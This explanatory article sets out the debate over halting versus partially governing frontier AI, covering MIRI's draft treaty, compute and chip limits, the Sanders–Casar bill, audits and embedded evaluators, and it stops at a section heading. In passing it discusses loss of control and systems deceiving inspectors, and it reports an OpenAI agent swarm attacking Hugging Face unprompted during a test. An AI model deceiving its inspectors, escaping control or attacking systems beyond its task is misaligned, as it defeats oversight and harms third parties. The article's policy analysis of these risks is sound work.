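# Full halt or partial governance of AI: the strategic disagreement and the "worst of both worlds" argument

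## The disagreement and the people on each side

The leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who think this could end in catastrophe want governments to intervene, but disagree about how far they should go. One group campaigns for an enforced international stop to the development of stronger systems. The other prefers to let development continue under audits, limits on its speed, and government powers over the companies.

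"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The systems that qualify change as AI improves. Writers debating a ban in 2023 gave the example of a frontier model that took more computing power to train than OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer systems have long since overtaken.

Computing power, or "compute", consists of the specialised chips and the computing time that developers use to train and run AI. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It matters politically because only a few companies design or make the chips, and most of the chips sit in enormous data centres, which governments can find more easily than they can find ideas.

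"Superintelligence" is AI much more capable than expert humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it. The worst fear about it is "loss of control", in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and people can no longer stop or correct it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call this the default outcome if superintelligence comes soon, and say it would likely lead to human extinction. Loss of control differs from misuse, where a person deliberately or carelessly directs an AI system towards harm, such as by making a biological weapon.

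### A quarrel among people who see the danger

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. Scott Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they could not agree on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help. This slightly overstates their agreement about the danger, because David Manheim, who took part, was surprised to meet people who expected AI systems to be safe more or less by default. Manheim also thought the vast majority of the differences were about predictions, not values.

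The two camps want roughly the same thing but disagree about how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, whether rival countries would keep a treaty, and what a legislature would pass. They also differ on which other dangers they weigh against those of AI. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI ends in death or steep decline within a century at over 50%. Both numbers are his own guesses, but they show how someone can fear AI a good deal and still oppose stopping it permanently. He favoured short, carefully designed pauses.

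### Those who want a halt

A "halt", or moratorium, is an enforced, international stop to the development of more capable frontier AI, lasting until agreed safety conditions are met. A "pause" is any stop to frontier development, including a short one or one that a single country adopts.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a halt. MIRI began in 2000 and worked for most of its history on technical AI safety, then shifted towards policy and public communication from 2023. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, of its governance team, write that the halt would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research. MIRI has since drafted a treaty to establish a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*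 (2025) lists the drawbacks: the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. MIRI thinks a race to superintelligence would be worse than these drawbacks.

PauseAI, a campaign group, holds that development should not resume while nobody knows how to build safe AI. But its *Mitigating pause failures* proposes a way to approve certain training runs (the computations that produce a new model), so that researchers could learn from larger systems if someone can assure their safety.

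ControlAI, another advocacy organisation, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence for the foreseeable future. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former British minister, took up that demand in February 2026. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he asked the United Kingdom to lead an international effort and cited arms-control treaties as evidence that rivals can agree on contentious issues. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

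On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published this side's broadest statement, which is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, along with the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

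It is hard to tell how many of these people want what MIRI wants. The statement concerns superintelligence, while MIRI's halt would cover frontier development well short of it, and the one-sentence statement has no details on enforcement. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's account of the launch, Hardin (2026) distinguishes the demand from slowing AI down and praises controllable tools for health, energy and education. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said there that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement of adequate safety measures. A signature therefore shows opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions, but not support for halting all frontier development.

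### Those who want partial measures

A "partial measure" is a rule or government power that constrains frontier AI without stopping it. People who favor partial measures differ from each other about as much as they differ from MIRI.

Anton Leicht, who writes on international AI policy, favours relatively light governance. He wrote *Press Play To Continue* in response to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would put a moratorium on building data centres. In it, he tells readers who care mainly or only about catastrophic risk to oppose a pause because of that risk. His programme begins with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. He would then build a closely supervised market for independent audits and add narrow rules wherever the audits reveal a failing. He thinks the current situation is luckier than people realise, since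 several private companies share the lead and democracies control most of the supply chain, and he does not want to risk losing these advantages.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that a halt would stop, so he has an interest in the answer. He has also given some of the industry's more alarming warnings about the risks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accepted that some government action will be necessary and asked government to intervene "as surgically as possible". By June 2026 he wanted more. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory testing and thought still more aggressive regulation might become necessary.

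The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasting scenarios, proposes a far heavier plan in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". It makes its recommendation through a story in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In this "controlled takeoff", AI capability keeps rising, but slowly, under international supervision and subject to safety conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two countries would locate nearly all AI chips, move them into data centres that each side can inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human minds and use AI systems at that level to work on making superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development in place of a race.

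Plan A includes a pause of several years and would need the kind of agreement between rival powers that MIRI wants. It belongs on this side of the dispute because its makers intend AI capability to keep rising once the agreement is in force. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they believe people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

### Positions in between

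Many people fit neither camp. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. They wanted the means to slow down, which people can support without having decided when to use them. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls this "building the brakes" and describes the case for it as quite strong.

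MIRI calls the brakes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier development on demand, whether or not anyone uses them. Barnett and Scher think an off switch should be uncontroversial even among people who doubt that a halt is needed, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

Alexander sorted the 2023 debate into five positions, and three of them lie between carrying on and stopping outright:

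- a simple pause of fixed length, such as six months;
- a "surgical" pause, which the leading developers would take just before dangerous systems arrive and end before their rivals catch up;
- a pause that lasts until governments have set up a regulator, on the model of the agency that approves medicines in the United States.

The choice between regulating AI and halting it depends largely on whether one expects inspectors to be able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If they can, licensing lets the safe systems through, and it may last longer than a ban, since many industries operate under heavy regulation for decades. But an advanced system might deceive its inspectors, or do harm from inside the test environment before anyone has approved it, in which case a regulator would only postpone the disaster.

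### Four possible trajectories

Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate each for four dangers. "Lock-in" here means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries jointly build the means to stop frontier AI, then probably use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
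| US national project | The US government races to build superintelligence first and to control AI development elsewhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments leave most decisions to the companies | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries hold back each other's AI projects by sabotage or the threat of it | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These are the judgements of two researchers who favour the first row, and they are not based on measurements. The researchers concede that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is "not a complete strategy". MIRI's *Summary*, a plainer account of the same report, places the world of April 2026 close to the light-touch row.

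The table doesn't cover every position in the present dispute. It has no row for a halt that only some countries join, or for Plan A, which would need most of the machinery of an off switch and would use it to slow development for a decade. Leicht's audits would presumably count as an improved light touch, which is one of the table's four rows.

### The "worst of both worlds" argument

The "worst of both worlds" argument applies to those gaps. It is the claim that an outcome between no intervention and a full halt is worse than no intervention, and it comes in two versions.

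- **A flawed pause:** a pause that lacks something essential, such as other countries' participation or limits on the AI that companies use internally, imposes the costs of stopping while dangerous development continues elsewhere or out of sight.
- **Government power without a halt:** a government that takes control of frontier AI and keeps building it adds the dangers of concentrated power and international rivalry to a danger of losing control that remains.

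Both claims are stronger than the complaint that half-measures fall short. A rule can fall well short of a halt and still be better than nothing, but the argument denies that half-measures are even that good. Leicht makes the case against flawed pauses under the heading "Second Best Is Worst". The table above gives some support to the version about government power. In it, a national project is rated worse than light touch for war and lock-in, no better for loss of control, and better only for misuse.

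The phrase "the worst of both worlds" has no clear origin in this dispute and is best treated as a common label. *In 10 years, all bets are off* quotes Amodei using it, but about a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws in the United States, not a halt to AI development. He feared the freeze would leave the country with neither state rules nor a national policy.

### Three questions that people run together

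Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one separates three questions: which outcome would be best, what to campaign for, and what to accept if offered.

Nora Belrose objects to a halt itself, so better campaign tactics would not answer her objection. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, her contribution to the 2023 debate, she doubted that the world could ever establish a global pause that worked as its advocates hope. She added that even a successful pause would do net harm, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

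Leicht mostly attacks the campaign. He grants his opponents their view of the risks and asks what Congress would produce if they won. A reader could accept everything he says about Congress and still believe a well-designed international halt would be the best outcome available. Campaigners can also ask for something other than what they think best. In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter requesting a six-month pause, yet the organisers of that year's debate could not find anyone to argue for one. Alexander's interpretation is that people had signed a watered-down compromise to show support for some other position.

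Which compromises to accept is a separate question, because rejecting a flawed offer rarely leads to the outcome one wanted. MIRI regards a global halt as the only sufficient response, but says that if a halt is not yet politically feasible, the world should start with an off switch. A Lawfare article defending New York's RAISE Act (then still a bill) and California's SB 1047 applied similar reasoning to much smaller measures. It conceded that critics had found real flaws in both, but argued that if such laws failed, the likely result was a worse law or none. That comparison is persuasive if each offer can be judged in isolation. It is much less certain if accepting a weak law now changes the chance of getting a strong one later, and the two camps disagree about whether it raises or lowers that chance.

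## What a full halt would require

MIRI's draft treaty for a full halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets numerical limits and includes a commentary on each article. MIRI's researchers describe the numbers as best guesses that need further study. In late 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

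The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. A technical body beneath the council would approve training runs, count chips and coordinate inspections. MIRI expects the two countries to bring in nearly every other country, partly by pressure and partly because only members could keep large numbers of AI chips.

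### The cap on training

The number of operations in a training run is a rough guide to how capable the resulting model will be. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft therefore counts operations:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
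- Above 10²⁴ FLOP (a trillion trillion operations), training is illegal, apart from exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The main cap was already below the compute used to train the best models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. MIRI chose a low cap because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because training methods improve each year, so the same compute produces more capable models. It compares the cap to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great naval powers to scrap existing warships.

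The separate limit on further training applies to models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty cannot recall the downloaded copies. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using existing models but would try to stop anyone from substantially modifying them.

### Why the limit is 16 chips

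A cap on training achieves little if people can train in secret. The draft therefore forbids clusters larger than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside declared, monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they share a task.

The time 16 H100 chips would need to perform 10²⁴ operations explains much of the choice. Each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and about twice as many in the less precise 8-bit format. MIRI assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, meaning that half of the chip's theoretical capacity goes into useful work, and calls these assumptions realistic but optimistic. The doubling and the halving cancel out, so 16 chips perform 16 × 989 trillion, or about 1.6×10¹⁶, useful operations a second and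 reach 10²⁴ in two years. With 16-bit arithmetic they would need four years.

The table extends the calculation to larger clusters and larger runs under the same assumptions, ignoring the efficiency that big clusters lose to communication.

| H100s | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²⁴ FLOP (the cap) | 5×10²⁴ FLOP (gpt-oss-120B) | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 10 years | 200 years |
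| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | 19 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 2 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 6 days | 4 months |

Reliable figures for the largest commercial models are scarce, so the last column shows a run a hundred times the size of the cap. Sixteen chips are far too few for a run that size. But if the limit were 1,000 chips, someone could exceed the cap in less than two weeks without declaring a cluster.

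Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Several hundred hidden chips might therefore escape notice, and they could exceed the cap within weeks. The draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, police work and whistleblowers to find them. MIRI set the cap below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous, which leaves some margin for error.

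The chip limit gives less protection against someone who starts from a downloaded model. On the same assumptions, 16 unmonitored chips would reach the 10²³ cap on further training in about 73 days, and a determined group could easily wait that long.

### Declared data centres, and chips that only run models

Each country would have 120 days to bring its larger clusters into declared facilities and list every chip in them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Small firms might have to move their chips into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

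MIRI argues that inspectors would have to track existing chips as well as new ones, even if new chips soon outnumber the old, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility.

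MIRI wants people to keep the AI services they have, so inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a model or running a finished one, which is called "inference". With 2025 methods, training requires the chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. Operators could connect the chips with slow cables so that the cluster could run models but not train them.

Mechanisms built into chips might eventually allow remote monitoring. MIRI's draft uses an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement would probably need on-site inspectors, helped by cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify.

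Inference-only hardware is attractive because it would preserve existing AI services while preventing new models. But the case for it depends on existing models being fairly harmless to run. In August 2025 MIRI thought they were, because they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence.

That judgement may already be out of date. Del Schlangen's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026) cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If METR is right, chips that can only run models can still be used to help design new models. The cap would keep developers from using the results in a large training run, but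 better methods would also make small runs more powerful. MIRI had warned that once AI can substantially automate its own development, a halt must control inference as well as training. It expected those controls to be more invasive, and thought that verifying permitted use might eventually become impossible.

### Why research would have to stop too

MIRI calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea". It wants them anyway, because AI capabilities come from both computing power and better algorithms, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other.

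MIRI uses an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued under a halt, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 3.7×10²² after three years, and the 16 permitted chips could train it in 27 days instead of two years. Governments could lower the chip limit to keep up, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and thinks it would be wrong in any case.

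Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and the agreement would fail if that approach succeeded.

The restricted fields would include better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design of more efficient AI chips. If the technical body banned a line of research outright, member countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

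Checking compliance would mean keeping track of people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organisations. These measures might well expose a large secret project, but they are much less likely to expose a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, and MIRI concedes this difficulty. Ideas are harder to track than chips because they don't leave a trail of purchases and electricity use.

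### Inspections and responses to violations

If credible evidence pointed to a secret site, the Executive Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have 24 hours to grant access. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

The voting rule is a problem because, as drafted, either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Every inspection needs the Council's consensus, and the two countries are its only initial members. MIRI partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent verification through their intelligence services, with access to everything the technical body collects. A refusal would presumably also alarm the other country, but that would be much less useful than an inspection.

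A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "protective actions", which may be drastic and even pre-emptive, and justifies them by the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. One reason it gives for gathering chips in known places is that other countries could disable them more easily. MIRI accepts that governments could abuse some of these powers, but expects a race to superintelligence to carry a greater risk of authoritarianism.

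### A halt that could last decades

MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that the field's methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first.

MIRI accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. It asks for a longer halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and because governments can end a long halt early if the work goes well. Some researchers hope AI systems will soon do the alignment research themselves, which would shorten the halt. MIRI thinks early systems may not be good enough at this research, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also need a way to get useful work from systems that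 might not be aligned themselves.

A ban on research would also slow safety work. A new technique for training safer models would have to be added to the approved list before anyone could use it in a run above 10²² FLOP, and nobody could retrain an existing frontier model beyond the 10²³ cap without an exemption. MIRI expects far harder alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, and under its halt researchers would have no such systems to study.

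The draft agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and researchers could keep studying existing models. PauseAI would approve some larger training runs so that researchers could learn from them. MIRI's more fundamental reply is that humanity might not recover from a failure in a more capable system, so building one to learn from it isn't worth the risk. That is a reasonable defence of stopping, and slow progress on safety matters less while capabilities aren't advancing. But if researchers can study the decisive problems only in systems that the agreement forbids, the conditions for ending the halt might never be met. A controlled takeoff would avoid this difficulty but carry more risk along the way.

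Since governments will not sign the whole agreement now, MIRI proposes to reach it in stages. Appendix C of the draft starts with confidence-building and transparency between countries and works up to the full restrictions, as arms control often has. MIRI also considers a staged version of the chip count, in which countries would declare sites with over 100,000 chips within ten days and those with over 10,000 in the following thirty. Staging the count would give states more opportunity to hide the smaller clusters. Delaying the full restrictions has the same effect on a larger scale, because more chips spread around the world and the models improve while diplomats build confidence.

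### The Sanders–Casar bill

A national proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is before the United States Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It is separate from the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders proposed in March.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

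Much of what a full halt would require depends on how superintelligence is defined, and Sanders and Casar's definition changed within three weeks. Their earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity.

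The bill covers less capable systems than either definition suggests. Schlangen reports in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research, so Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies are developing now. He objects to punishing developers for what a system could do, and notes that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent. Supporters of a halt see a purpose in this breadth, because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late.

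Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected to the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He wrote on the day of the announcement, before the full text was out (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Marcus had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But he called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI capabilities, and too concerned with hypothetical risks at the expense of present ones.

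He is partly right that the ban is unilateral. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements, but the domestic ban and pause would take effect without them. MIRI itself estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, which supports his worry. Until other countries join, the bill would create a national pause rather than a halt.

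On whether a halt should be permanent, Marcus is closer to MIRI than the bill is. He prefers Anthony Aguirre's wording, which would let developers build stronger general systems once they had shown a capable independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. MIRI's agreement would also end when certain safety conditions were met. But Aguirre's wording relies on the authority to judge whether each company has met the standard, while MIRI thinks no regulator yet knows how to tell whether an advanced system is aligned.

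### The parts a halt cannot do without

Campaigners disagree about how much AI development to stop. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, describes a ControlAI bill that would prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue. He agrees with MIRI that a ban in one country is not enough. The rest of this list follows MIRI's reasoning, under which a halt fails without any of these parts:

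- The United States and China both take part, and together they bring in or restrain every other country that could build superintelligence.
- Inspectors can locate existing chips as well as new ones, and can check how people use them without having to trust the owners.
- Restrictions cover research as well as compute.
- Once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, the rules also cover their use inside companies.
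- Member countries are able and willing to act against anyone who breaks the agreement or stays outside it.
- The halt begins before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous system, and it can last until the safety problems are solved.

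## What partial governance would do, and what power it would give governments

A halt requires governments to have the power to order every developer to stop. Partial measures give them less power, but how much less varies widely. A company required by law to publish its safety plan still makes all its own decisions, while a law that lets officials forbid a training run allows them to overrule the company on its most important one.

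The table orders six kinds of measure by how much power they give the state. The order is approximate because the details of a law can matter more than its category. For example, officials would have little discretion over a waiting period that Congress fixed at 60 days, but an agency that could extend the wait indefinitely would have something close to a veto.

| Measure | What a company must do | Who can say no | Can it stop development? | Nearest real example |
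|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and whistleblower rules | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, leave staff free to raise alarms | Only the company | No | Laws in California and New York |
| Independent audits | Let outsiders check its safety controls | Only the company, unless a law attaches consequences to a bad audit | No | White House Accord (voluntary) |
| Evaluators inside the company | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee | Only the company | No, but outsiders may see trouble before release | Anthropic's arrangement with METR (voluntary) |
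| Authority to block a model | Submit models for testing and obey the result | A government agency | Yes, usually one model at a time | The European Union's power over models on its market |
| Waiting periods | Keep a new model out of AI research for a set time | Nobody during the wait, because the rule is automatic | It delays development | Anthropic's 14-day wait (voluntary) |
| State control of compute | Stay under a limit on chips or computing, or get permission to exceed it | The government | Yes, if the limit is low enough | American export controls, which apply only to sales abroad |

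### Disclosure and audits

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, belongs at the bottom of the scale. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state, and not punish employees who report dangers. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model.

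These laws help because outsiders can't respond to a danger they don't know about. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi says the risk reports that companies already publish are often alarming and enlightening. But he doubts that a law could require a report that is hard for an unwilling company to game. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real".

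Leicht favours a three-step plan that moves from transparency to supervised audits and then to narrow rules, becoming stricter only as evidence comes in. He wants overlapping disclosure rules at state, federal and international level, and governments that can use the information. He thinks governments could carry out the whole plan within months to years and are only a little behind schedule. He doesn't believe that a serious risk calls for one decisive act, because nobody knows enough about the future of the technology to choose the right one. The narrow rules could in principle include a power to block models, but he doesn't commit to that. Until governments write those rules, a company could ignore a damning audit.

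The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is roughly comparable to Leicht's audits, but without the tight supervision. President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they are hacking systems they should not touch. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor then checks it too. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

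The government has no part in any of these layers and doesn't appoint the auditor. The accord sets no common method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise made alongside the president, which might be embarrassing but wouldn't be illegal.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access similar to an employee's, and can watch how it trains and uses models day to day. An auditor who visits occasionally sees mostly what the company has prepared.

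This was the first step in the plan that Amodei published in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similarly bad aims could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this estimate.

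The attack does show why access before release matters. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that it happened during an internal test that included an unreleased model. A regulator who examined only finished products would not have examined that model until after the damage was done.

Amodei's other two steps need governments. In the first, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He was explicit that it "does not mean halting model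 training or technical progress".

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and in October it agreed to independent assessment by METR, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported. The blogger thezvi praises the commitment but says the evaluators so far have less access than an employee. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and he thinks employee-level access has turned out to be expensive and annoying even for companies that mean well.

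Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The voluntary version is weaker than bank supervision, because bank supervisors work for agencies that can restrict a bank's business or impose penalties, while METR can only report what it finds. METR's independence is also open to challenge. Hot Air, in a hostile and partisan article, claims that the organisations able to do this work share funders and personal ties with Anthropic. The article doesn't show that any evaluator has gone easy on the company, but a law that let companies choose their own evaluators would invite that suspicion. Amodei's later proposal would allow evaluators from the government or from private organisations it licenses.

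### The power to block a model

A power to block would let someone outside the company stop it from going ahead. The European Union already has a limited version. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power covers models on the European market, so it does little about a model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratories.

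Amodei asked for an American version in June 2026. Independent testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft before they carry passengers.

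On 30 November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law built on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Lifland (2026) quotes the key passages in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents publicly and assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily.

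Under the pacing principle, an agency would also set capability thresholds and the safety and security measures required at each one. It could block a model that passed a threshold without those measures, even if nobody had shown that it was about to cause harm. Hot Air reports that for this role Amodei has in mind the federal government's existing AI testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

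If an agency may act only against an "unacceptable risk", officials have to show that a particular model is dangerous, probably against a company with better data and more lawyers. If a threshold applies, the company has to show that it has the required protections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that in October Anthropic's lobbyists promoted a still narrower rule, an industry draft that would have limited blocking to cases of imminent catastrophic harm (Common Dreams, 2026). An agency with only that power might have to wait until it was nearly too late to act.

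Either kind of blocking requires officials to judge how dangerous a model is. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects their decisions to be contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He supports giving them this power anyway because he thinks companies can't be relied on to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

Amodei would leave other checks in place. In passages that the blogger thezvi quotes, he says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states may exceed. Companies that obeyed it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. But courts can award damages only after the harm, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to sue.

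### Slowing AI that builds AI

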